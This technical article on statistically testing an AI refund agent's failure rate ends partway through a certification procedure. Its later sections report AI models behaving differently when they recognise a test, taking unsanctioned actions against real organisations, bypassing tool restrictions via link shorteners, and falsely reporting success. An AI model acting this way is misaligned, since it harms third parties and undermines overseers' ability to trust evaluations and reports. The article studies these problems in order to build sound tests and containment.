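The US defence department's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, uses severity and autonomy to set the amount of checking software needs, not a failure rate. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine. Software that acts autonomously and could cause a loss of $1 million or more needs in-depth safety testing and analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code. If a person has to complete each command and the possible loss is between $100,000 and $1 million, safety testing alone is enough.

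A single wrong refund of $100 falls into the standard's lowest severity class. But one flaw, such as a misread policy change, could affect every request. If nobody noticed for a month, the loss could reach $1 million (10,000 refunds of $100), which is two classes higher. If the shop noticed within a day, the loss would be about $33,000, which is still in the lowest class. The right severity class therefore depends partly on how quickly the shop would detect a fault.

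### How the limits compare with safety integrity levels

Industrial safety engineers widely use a scale for such limits from IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines four safety integrity levels for a safety function, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high. The standard has two sets of bands for these levels, but descriptions often give only one. Khlaaf, for example, describes the levels only as a probability of failure on demand. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* reproduces both sets from the second edition, and they match the final draft of the first edition, IEC (1997).

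| Level | At most one demand a year: probability of dangerous failure per demand | More frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first set of bands doesn't apply to the shop's agent, because it meets 10,000 demands a month. Under those bands, the shop's limit of 0.1%, or 10⁻³ per request, would be level 2 and almost level 3. Under the bands that do apply, it doesn't reach even level 1. Ten failures in a month of 730 hours is 0.014 an hour, about 1,400 times the level 1 limit. To reach level 1, the agent would have to make fewer than one unauthorised refund in about 1.4 million requests.

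Using the wrong bands can also make a requirement too strict. King describes a pressure-relief function at an oil and gas site that had about 22 demands a year. The correct calculation gave level 1, while the per-demand calculation gave the more expensive level 2. The results differ because King's function, once broken, stays broken until someone repairs it, so extra demands don't make it break more often. An agent, however, can make a new mistake on every request, so its failures rise with traffic.

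The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the bands concern dangerous failures and a wrong refund isn't dangerous. The shop also couldn't earn a level by counting failures. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, second edition, 2010) accepts that the probability of failures caused by design faults can't in general be quantified. Developers may claim the target for a safety function if they have met all of the standard's requirements, including those on how they build it. Khlaaf doubts that such methods carry over to trained models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The standard also leaves the choice of level to people who know the application.

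### Failures that an uptime measure misses

Many service agreements promise uptime, the share of time during which a system responds. An agent can respond all month and still fail many customers. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes four such failures in agents that manage computer networks, and each has an equivalent in the shop.

| Failure | In the shop | Record that would reveal it |
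|---|---|---|
| Stale information | The agent applies last month's refund policy | Policy version and age of the data used |
| Repeated action | A payment call times out after the money has left, and the agent pays again | An identifier that stays the same across retries |
| Partly applied change | The customer gets the money, but the order still shows a refund due | Confirmation of each step, and how to undo it |
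| Fallback that relaxes policy | The fraud check is down, so the agent carries on without it | What triggered the fallback, and which rules still applied |

In all four cases the servers are up and the customer gets a polite reply. The repeated payment also breaks the assumption that each unauthorised refund costs at most $100, because the cap applies to each payment separately. If every retry carries the same identifier, the payment service can detect the duplicate and pay only once.

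Erman and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs propose an architecture, Reliability Assurance Intelligence, to catch these failures. Engineers first describe what a service may do, including its actions, their outside effects and its fallback modes. They then use this description to derive a reliability profile for that service, listing what the system must check, record, be able to recover and make available for audit at each phase. For the refund agent, the critical phase is the payment. The agent can change its plans freely before then, but the payment needs a record linking it to the customer's request, the policy version and the authorisation.

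An observer program compares the service's records with the profile while the service runs. It treats a missing record as a finding, because the shop can't justify or safely undo a payment it can't trace. A second program keeps the records compact in normal operation and adds detail after warning signs such as repeated retries, but it may never drop a record the profile requires.

The architecture is a proposal and has no experimental results yet. Erman and colleagues say what would count against it. For example, one of their hypotheses fails if the observer finds nothing beyond what ordinary monitoring would have caught. They exclude attacks and fabricated evidence. A complete record can show which policy version the agent used without showing that the agent understood it, so the shop would still have to check the agent's decisions.

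The profile is useful even to a team that never builds the rest. Before testing starts, its engineers can list what could go wrong in each phase of a refund and add these problems to the definition of failure.

### Escalation, abandonment and refusal

Many requests end in neither a clear success nor a clear error. The agent may refuse or pass the customer to a clerk, or the customer may leave halfway. Zhao wants the claim to specify in advance how to score each ending. If the agent correctly resolves 8,300 of its 10,000 requests in a month, its failure rate depends on how many of the other 1,700 count as failures.

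| Ending | Requests | Failure rate if this and all rows above count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision or payment | 150 | 1.5% |
| Refusal of a refund that was due | 100 | 2.5% |
| Customer left before a decision | 250 | 5.0% |
| Handover to a clerk | 1,200 | 17.0% |

The same month's results could therefore meet a 2% limit or exceed it by 15 points. Under the shop's claim, a handover is acceptable only if the policy requires it, as with refunds above $100. If 900 of the 1,200 handovers meet this test, the other 300 count as failures. Refusing a refund that the policy rules out is a correct decision. An abandoned request is harder to judge, because the customer may have given up or found the answer they needed. Counting every abandoned request as a failure is the cautious choice. The failure rate is then (150 + 100 + 250 + 300) / 10,000 = 8%, which is above the 2% limit.

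The agent could meet the claim by handing over anything difficult if handovers never counted against it, but a developer would be tempted to make it guess if they always did. Zhao cites a study of three language model families by Zhou and colleagues. It found that models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often and avoided fewer questions, but also gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. The shop therefore needs its first two claims together.

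### Conditions that empty a claim

A claim can also be easy to meet because its conditions exclude the difficult requests. Suppose the shop limits its 2% promise to requests with a complete order record, a single payment method and tools that all respond within two seconds. Of the 10,000 monthly requests, 7,000 qualify and 35 of those fail, a rate of 0.5%. Of the 3,000 that don't qualify, 360 fail, or 12%. The shop meets its promise even though almost 4% of all requests fail, because the promise covers only 35 of the month's 395 failures.

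Some exclusions are legitimate, and a claim without any would be nearly impossible to test. But an exclusion protects customers from the agent's failures only if the excluded requests never reach the agent. The shop's software could, for example, send every message in Portuguese to a clerk. If the agent answers those messages instead, its failures still affect customers, even though the claim doesn't count them.

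The shop should therefore publish the share of requests that meet the conditions, here 70%, next to the failure rate. It should also use only conditions that a program can check when the request arrives. If a condition is "the customer explains the problem clearly", the person scoring the test may be tempted to decide, after seeing a failure, that the explanation was unclear.

### Whether open-ended goals can be specified

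All of this assumes that someone can define failure in advance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that classical reliability depends on a definition of failure, an operational profile and a measure of exposure, and that all three are still ill-defined for agents. The paper instead measures properties such as consistency and robustness, but expresses the hope that engineers will eventually formalise all three.

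Zhao thinks the classical concepts still apply and only the modelling gets harder. But Zhao also regards a full framework for agents as unfinished, which makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, including Zhao, present a method that assumes every task starts in a fresh session, and they say agents with memory and tools violate this assumption.

Benthall and Clark say the company that uses the agent should write its specification. They suggest listing everyone affected, turning each of the company's objectives into something measurable, and imagining that the agent achieves all of them perfectly. If the result is perverse, the specification needs another constraint. For example, an agent told only to close requests quickly could refund everyone, so the shop needs a limit on unauthorised refunds.

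They also point out that once a company has specified its goals well, it may not need a large language model for the core of the task. Ordinary code can check whether an order is within 30 days and under $100. The shop could use the model only to understand what the customer wants, which would leave fewer decisions that need a statistical guarantee.

Refunds are a fairly easy case because the shop already has a written policy. No list of rules is likely to capture a goal like "Keep our customers happy". The shop can still usually name outcomes it won't accept, such as paying the wrong person, and limit its guarantee to those, but this leaves the quality of the agent's other work unguaranteed. According to *Separating Capability from Permission*, agents that carry out open-ended workflows autonomously fail more often through errors in design or specification than through mistakes in execution,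 so many of the failures could fall outside the guarantee.

A precise specification can also be a bad one. Khlaaf warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended, since what they intended can cause harm. If the shop wrote a policy that cheated customers out of refunds, an agent could follow it perfectly and meet all three claims.

Zhao suggests judging a specification by whether independent assessors can interpret the same outcomes consistently. The shop can try this before paying for any large test by having two people separately score the same 200 finished requests. If they disagree on ten, or 5%, the definition of failure is too loose to test a 2% limit and needs rewriting.

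## Choosing test tasks and building the test environment

Once its scorers agree on what counts as a failure, the shop needs requests to test the agent on and a safe place to run it. The choice of requests depends on whether the shop wants to improve the agent or estimate how often it fails.

### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, a team looks for requests that break its agent so that it can improve the agent. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and checks whether the evidence supports a stated claim. He compares the two to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the learner may drive.

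Results from debug testing don't measure a failure rate. A skilled tester might trigger 100 of IBM's "5,000-year" faults in a week, and the list would look alarming even though users would rarely encounter those faults.

Suppose the shop's developers write 200 awkward requests and the agent fails 60 of them. They can learn from the 60 failures, but they can't compare the 30% failure rate with the 2% limit, because nobody knows how often customers make such requests. If they instead draw 200 requests at random from the shop's records and the agent fails three, they learn little about how to fix it, but they get evidence about whether it meets the limit. The shop needs both sets and should keep them separate. Once developers have adjusted the agent until it passes a set of requests, its score on that set overstates its reliability and can't support a claim.

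Zhao thinks most benchmarks made of deliberately hard tasks are closer to debug testing. They can still support a claim about use if someone can justify the link between their tasks and the real ones.

### Estimating the operational profile from a log

An acceptance test needs the operational profile, which the shop can estimate from the log of refund requests that its human clerks handled. The shop sorts the requests into groups and counts the requests in each. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) recommends groups whose members are about equally difficult. The shop should also be able to tell which group a request belongs to when it arrives. The paper's case study, on reading chemical hazard records, grouped substances by how many hazard statements the official record listed. Tunctürk and colleagues note that sorting a real usage log would need a substitute,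 such as molecule size, because the number of hazard statements is part of the answer the agent had to find.

If m of the M requests in the log belong to a group, they put the group's expected share between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

Here s acts as a number of imaginary extra requests. The lower end of the range is the group's share if none of them belongs to the group, and the upper end is its share if all of them do. With s = 2, two repeat claims (requests for a refund that the shop has already paid) among 200 requests give a range of 0.99% to 1.98%, and 100 among 10,000 give a range of 1.00% to 1.02%.

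This range reflects only uncertainty about the starting assumptions. It leaves out sampling error, which is the larger uncertainty for rare groups. If 2 of 200 requests are repeat claims, the 95% confidence interval for their true share runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The shop should therefore use the longest log it can from a period in which its business hasn't changed much.

Customers may also write differently to an agent than to a clerk, and some may try tricks they wouldn't try on a person. Zhao adds that logs can contain too few examples of important groups and that privacy rules limit what a company can use. He suggests dating each profile, listing its gaps, and checking whether it helps predict what happens in later use.

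Even when the profile is uncertain, more test runs can help more than a better log. Tunctürk and colleagues, for example, assessed a system of three models that voted on each answer. With the share of easy tasks fixed at 20%, the range for the system's failure probability was 2.6 percentage points wide. Letting the share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range only to 3.8 points.

Two requests in the same group can also differ in wording. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That model is old, but *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example from PHMForge, a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial machines. The pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the questions were phrased in the vague way operators talk.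 The shop should therefore test with customers' actual messages, including the typos and missing order numbers, rather than a developer's tidy summary.

### Testing rare requests more often

If the shop draws 1,000 test requests at random, only about ten will be repeat claims, although the agent may lose the most money on them. The shop can test more of them and correct for this by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real requests, as in the formula for the failure probability per demand. The figures are illustrative.

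| Group | Share of requests | Test runs | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund to one card | 90% | 400 | 4 | 1% | 0.90% |
| Partial refund or gift card | 9% | 300 | 15 | 5% | 0.45% |
| Repeat claim | 1% | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.20% |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 79 | 7.9% | 1.55% |

The agent failed 7.9% of the test runs, but its estimated failure rate in real use is 1.55%, which is below the 2% limit. However, 1,000 runs may be too few to support this claim with 95% confidence.

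Suppose the agent paid the customer a second time in 15 of the 60 repeat claims it failed, and made no other unauthorised refunds in the test. The estimated rate of unauthorised refunds is then 1% × 15/300 = 0.05%, half the shop's limit. With only ten repeat claims, the test would have had a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding no double payments.

Oversampling leaves fewer runs for ordinary requests. In this test, the standard error of the overall failure rate (the typical size of the sampling error) is 0.46 points. It would have been 0.38 points with 900, 90 and 10 runs in the three groups. The most precise overall estimate would come from only mild oversampling, with roughly 790, 175 and 35 runs. Extra repeat claims are useful if the shop wants to know about repeat claims in particular.

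The 400 ordinary runs also can't rule out a rare problem in a very common group. If the agent made an unauthorised refund on one ordinary request in 1,000, the test would miss it two times out of three. The true overall rate would then be about 0.14%, which is over the limit.

The correction works only if the shop draws requests at random within each group. If a developer picks the 300 hardest repeat claims, multiplying by 1% doesn't make them typical. An error in a group's share also distorts the estimate. If repeat claims are 2% of requests rather than 1%, the estimate for double payments rises from 0.05% to 0.10%, which is the limit.

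### Choosing an environment

The shop has several places to run these requests, and none of them reproduces everything about production.

| Environment | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Mock tools that return prepared replies | Which calls the agent attempts | Whether the calls would have worked, and what they would have changed |
| Resettable copy of the production systems | The state of orders and payments after a complete run | Problems caused by live data, heavy traffic or services missing from the copy |
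| Simulated users | How the agent handles long conversations, at low cost | How real customers would respond |
| Replayed past requests | How the agent handles real wording and a realistic mix of cases | How a customer would have answered a question that the clerk never asked |
| Shadow operation, where the agent sees live requests but can't act | What the agent would do with today's requests | What would have happened after the withheld action |

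Test builders often combine a simulated user with databases that the agent can change, as in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the user everything the task requires.

For the refund agent, a resettable copy is probably the best starting point, because the claims are about payments. Resetting it between runs matters because the agent's behaviour depends on what it finds. If one run leaves an order marked as refunded, the next run on that order becomes a repeat refund claim.

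The way information reaches the agent can affect its performance. In one experiment, PHMForge replaced working tools with retrieved text that contained equivalent data. On five battery tasks, the agent passed all three attempts at every task with the tools, but did so on only one task with the text. Five tasks are very few, but it would still be risky to test an agent with order records pasted into the prompt and assume that it will do equally well when it has to look them up.

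Shadow operation avoids most of the guesswork about customers. A clerk handles the request while the agent records what it would have done, and the shop compares the two. But the clerk may be wrong, so someone has to examine the disagreements. The agent also never has to deal with what follows from its own questions and mistakes, which is one reason to follow shadow operation with a staged release to a small share of customers.

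### Simulated and real users

A language model can play thousands of customers for very little money, but it often writes long, unrealistic messages if developers simply tell it to act as a user, as Hathidara, Yu and colleagues point out in *MirrorBench* (2026). They compared simulated users with real ones on four public datasets and found systematic gaps. Three of their measures concern variety of vocabulary, and in the other three a language model judges how human the messages seem. To calibrate the judges, they also compared humans with humans and simulators with simulators.

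*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found that simulated users differ from people in consistent ways. These differences don't average out over many runs, as random ones would. If simulated customers always give the order number in their first message, a tester won't learn from another 10,000 runs how the agent copes with people who don't.

By design, MirrorBench doesn't measure whether the agent completed its task, so the shop can't use it to find out how far a simulated success rate is from the real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures this gap by replacing the simulator in τ-bench with people. The agent, tasks and scoring stay the same, so the difference in scores isolates the effect of the users. *Lost in Simulation*, which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users in agent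 tests.

The shop can run a small version of this experiment by recruiting people to play the customer in 100 of its simulated tasks. If the agent succeeds 95 times with simulated customers and 88 times with people, the seven-point gap is larger than the 2% failure rate the shop wants to promise, so it shouldn't base the promise on simulated customers.

Simulated users are still useful for finding faults. In BLINDSPOT, for example, they persuaded agents over several turns to break policy, and a developer can fix that kind of weakness whether or not real customers talk that way.

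### Do benchmark results carry over to real work?

Published benchmarks would save the shop a lot of effort if their results applied to its own requests. Most benchmarks start from finished work that is easy to score. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started instead from what seven companies needed agents to do, and spent about a month with each. One company asked for help converting Word documents into structured data. The team learned in meetings that the agent would also have to work out the phases of a clinical trial, the rules that trigger each visit and the constraints between them. Where no answer key existed, the team used real decisions, such as which job applicants a company had invited to interview.

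This produced 94 tasks in six fields. Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and four agent products. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 61.85 in Cursor and 53.45 in Codex, another sign of how much the harness matters. Average scores by field ranged from 30.0 for human resources to 62.0 for technology research. As of December 2026, these models are several generations old, so the best current scores are presumably higher.

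Small differences in these scores mean little. Lu and colleagues ran the best combination three times and reported a 95% interval of ±1.83 points, but 1.83 is the standard deviation of the three runs. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives about ±4.5 points. The lead over Codex is probably real, but the lead over Cursor may be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on how the tasks are weighted, so two companies with different workloads could rank the same agents differently. Claude Opus 4.6 in Codex had a higher average score than Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code (53.45 against 50.78). But when the fields were weighted by the cost of the human labour they would replace, Gemini was slightly ahead, with $89,000 to $133,000 of work against $86,000 to $129,000 for Claude.

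The low scores may just mean that the tasks are hard, so they don't quite show the large gap between research benchmarks and production that Lu and colleagues infer from them. Lu and colleagues also didn't check whether AlphaEval scores predicted how well the agents performed at the seven companies. Their analysis of individual failures may be more useful. When a purchasing problem had no solution, in most responses the agent invented one instead of reporting that the requirements conflicted. The shop's test should therefore include requests that the agent can't satisfy, such as a refund to a card that no longer exists.

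They also surveyed 27 companies with AI products between December 2025 and January 2026. After an update, 17 of the 27 had low confidence that the new version was better. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and only three had structured test sets with automated scoring. At 19, developers did the testing alongside their other work. All 27 were affiliated with one startup accelerator, which had invited 50 companies, so the results apply more to young companies than to banks or hospitals.

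Patel and colleagues propose judging benchmarks by their predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between how agents rank on the benchmark and how they rank on tasks outside it. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means one ranking is useless for predicting the other. They would test predictive validity on held-out tasks, a different type of equipment, and reworded versions of the same tasks.

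Patel and colleagues' main evidence is a competition with 149 teams, which compared scores on a public leaderboard with scores on hidden tasks. The correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution track. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the execution track runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so its public ranking might have been misleading, useless or moderately informative. Patel and colleagues also cite Bandel and colleagues' analysis of six agent benchmarks, in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

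For the shop, the more important result is that hidden scores in the planning track averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones. A correlation helps with choosing between agents, but the shop's claim is about one agent's failure rate. If every agent lost exactly 11 points, the rankings would match perfectly and every promise based on the public scores would still be wrong. Scores can drop even more when the equipment changes. On PHMForge, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors, even though the tasks had the same format.

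*Beyond Static Leaderboards* is a position paper that draws on one field, industrial maintenance, and runs no new controlled experiments. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking rankings to outcomes in real use, such as how often operators override the agent. So there is some evidence that scores change when the tasks change, but almost none on how well any benchmark predicts failures in production. The shop can sensibly use benchmarks to pick three or four candidates to test on its own requests.

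### When the model recognises a test

A test built from the shop's own log still relies on the agent behaving the same way in the test as in use. A language model may notice that it is being tested, for example because the customer's name is "Test User" or every order dates from the same day. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, or test recognition. Ordinary software can't tell a test from real use unless someone programs it to.

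Suppose an agent fails 1% of requests when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of test runs but in only 10% of real requests. The measured failure rate would be 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5% = 1.16%, while the real rate would be 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 5% = 4.6%. Running the test ten times as often would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate.

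The failure rates are invented, but the 96% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

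A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. In its own audit, Anthropic looked for cases in which awareness seemed to affect a choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. As cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached the score at which awareness was linked to a concrete choice or action, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for the effect of awareness.

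Recognising a test probably affects the refund agent's mistakes less than its restraint. It doesn't help an agent that misreads the gift-card policy, but it could strongly affect whether the agent follows a rule it could get away with breaking.

Testers can make a test more realistic and harder to recognise by using real messages, believable dates and a full order history. This helps, but models are also getting better at detecting what's missing. Testers can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This comparison is weak because strange requests may be both easier to recognise as tests and harder to handle, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

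Developers with access to the model's internals can suppress the signal that represents "this is a test" and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that testers steered Mythos Preview in this way. It argues that outside evaluators need the same access, and warns that they may soon struggle to verify rigorous safety claims without it. The shop can't do this because it reaches its model through a vendor's interface. Steering may also disturb other parts of the model's behaviour, which would make the result harder to interpret.

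Shadow operation is the most practical option for the shop because the requests are real. The agent might still detect that its payments never go through, so the shop should look most closely at what the agent does before the shop first withholds an action.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with its cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where,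 when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

They therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it believes the situation is simulated. This seems right. If the refund agent pays out a fraudulent claim in the test environment, the shop should take the failure seriously. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the agent may have refused only because it recognised the test.

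### Keeping the test away from the real world

The AISI case also shows that a test can do real damage. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, but testers can also enable it by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. It then searched about 481 million and found no others of similar severity.

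When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Unintended actions also occur outside hacking exercises. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says that the real-world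 impact was minimal and that these cases were significantly less severe than the hacking incidents, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

As the link-shortening case shows, a limit inside one tool covers only the routes its developer thought of. It is safer to cut the connection at the network level, where the agent can't influence it.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs its tests and environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that Anthropic added for models that aggressively probe the test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. The check blocks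 the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's review also found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

The shop needs less than this, but it should give its test copy a payment account that can't move money, a mail server that delivers nothing, and no production passwords. Before the agent runs, an engineer should try to reach a public website and the real payment service from inside the copy and confirm that both fail. Isolation makes the test less realistic. If the agent normally checks parcels on a courier's website, a blocked page changes the task and may reveal that it's a test, so the shop should build a local stand-in for that site.

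## Deciding whether a run succeeded or failed

A run in the test copy leaves a log of the agent's actions and a database that the agent may have changed. The oracle turns these into a verdict. If 2% of its verdicts are wrong, the number of failures falsely reported or missed can be as high as the number the shop's limit allows.

### Four kinds of oracle

A state check compares the database at the end of a run with the correct one, as in *τ-Bench*. It takes little compute, always gives the same result on the same data, and passes any run that ends in the correct state, whatever steps the agent took.

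A trajectory check applies rules such as "check the customer's identity before paying" to the log. Programs are good at checking rules about the order and amounts of calls, but not at judging the quality of an explanation.

Human reviewers can judge explanations too, but they're slow and sometimes disagree. At four minutes a run, 10,000 runs would take one person about four months of full-time work. Many teams therefore use a language model as a judge. It reads the log and the policy and returns a verdict within seconds, but the team has to measure its error rates.

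### Two refunds on which the checks disagree

Suppose someone asks for an $80 refund, and the agent pays it to the right card and updates the order without checking who she is. She is the real customer, so the database ends up as it should. The run passes the state check but fails the trajectory check, and it should count as a failure because the agent would have handled an impostor's request the same way.

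In another run, the agent checks the customer's identity, finds the order, reads the policy, pays $80 and sends the confirmation. The payment service accepts the call, but the bank rejects the transfer a minute later because the customer has closed the card. The log satisfies every rule, but the customer hasn't received the money. Only the state check catches this failure, and only if it runs after the bank has replied. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for runs in which the agent confidently reports a result that the final state contradicts.

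The opposite problem, a correct final state reached by breaking the rules, seems to be common. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call it corrupt success. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts. Four of their rules compare what the agent read, said and did:

- its actions obey the policy
- its statements about the policy are accurate
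- it did what it claims to have done
- the prices, dates and other data it gives the customer match what the tools returned

Two more rules cover whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Of the runs that passed the benchmark's own check, 27% to 78% broke at least one of the six rules. All four runs passed the benchmark's check on 18% to 58% of tasks, but they passed the check and also satisfied the rules on only 2% to 24%.

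These figures may be too high. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of six rules, and these errors are independent, it will fail 11% of flawless runs. But *Willful Disobedience* (2026) used a different checker and also found a high rate. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on τ-bench's successor, 48 contained at least one procedural violation, such as a missing confirmation. Newer models probably break fewer rules.

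The shop therefore needs both kinds of check, and it has to decide which rule violations count as failures. A skipped identity check clearly should, but if every missing courtesy counted too, no agent would meet a 2% limit on failures.

Reviewers with little time should start with the actions that change state. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared τ-bench runs with a correct reference run. Each extra mismatch in the number of state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, compared with 1% to 19% for actions that only gather information. This is partly circular, because a skipped look-up hardly affects the score when a benchmark grades the final database. Still, state-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps, so checking them first saves a lot of reading.

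### How a judge's errors distort the failure rate

Suppose the agent really fails 1% of requests. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of successes. Over 10,000 runs, it would give these verdicts on average:

| | Flagged as failure | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real successes | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The apparent failure rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, so the agent would seem to exceed its 2% limit. More than two thirds of the flags are false alarms, because a small error rate on 9,900 successes produces more errors than a large one on 100 failures.

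In general, if R is the true failure rate, t the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of successes that it wrongly flags, the apparent rate A is

A = t · R + f · (1 − R)

This judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below one in six and understates it when the true rate is higher. Lee, Zeng and colleagues describe the same pattern for accuracy scores in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and point out that an apparent improvement between two models may come from the judge.

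A lenient judge is more dangerous for the shop. If it never raises a false alarm but misses half the failures, an agent that fails 3% of requests will appear to fail 1.5% and meet the limit.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for R gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

R = (A − f) / (t − f)

Here, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate. The formula is exact if the shop knows t and f. In practice, the shop has to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of runs that people and the judge have both labelled.

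When failures are rare, false alarms make up most of the apparent failure rate, so a small error in f changes the result a lot. The same apparent rate means a true rate of 1.6% if f is really 1.5%, but 0.4% if f is 2.5%. Assuming an f of 3% gives an impossible negative failure rate.

Suppose people label 500 runs as successful, and the judge flagged ten of them. The estimate of f is 2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%. Even if every other quantity were known exactly, the agent's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.2%, so the shop wouldn't know whether it met the limit. Having the judge label another million runs wouldn't help, because that wouldn't narrow the uncertainty in f.

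Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend labelling about ten runs of each kind before deciding how to divide the rest of the effort. In the worked example, the remaining labels should cover about 46 successes for every failure, because an error in t affects only the rare failures.

The correction also works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction's variance grows with 1/(t − f)², so halving the gap between t and f doubles the standard error. The paper also warns against using one calibration set for several models, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. If release 1.1 of the refund agent writes more convincing closing messages, the judge may miss more of its failures, and the shop would then be correcting with the wrong t.

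The shop could instead use the judge as a filter. People would read all 288 flagged runs to remove the false alarms. They would also read a random 1,000 of the 9,712 runs the judge passed, to estimate how many failures it missed. With these 1,288 reviews, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, compared with about 0.28 if people labelled 1,288 random runs without a judge.

### Certifying an agent with an imperfect judge

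*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) uses the correction to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. With the shop's numbers, the test works as follows.

1. The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at or above the limit α, here 2%. The shop certifies the agent only if the data reject this hypothesis. It also chooses ζ, the acceptable chance of certifying an agent that doesn't meet the limit, here 5%.
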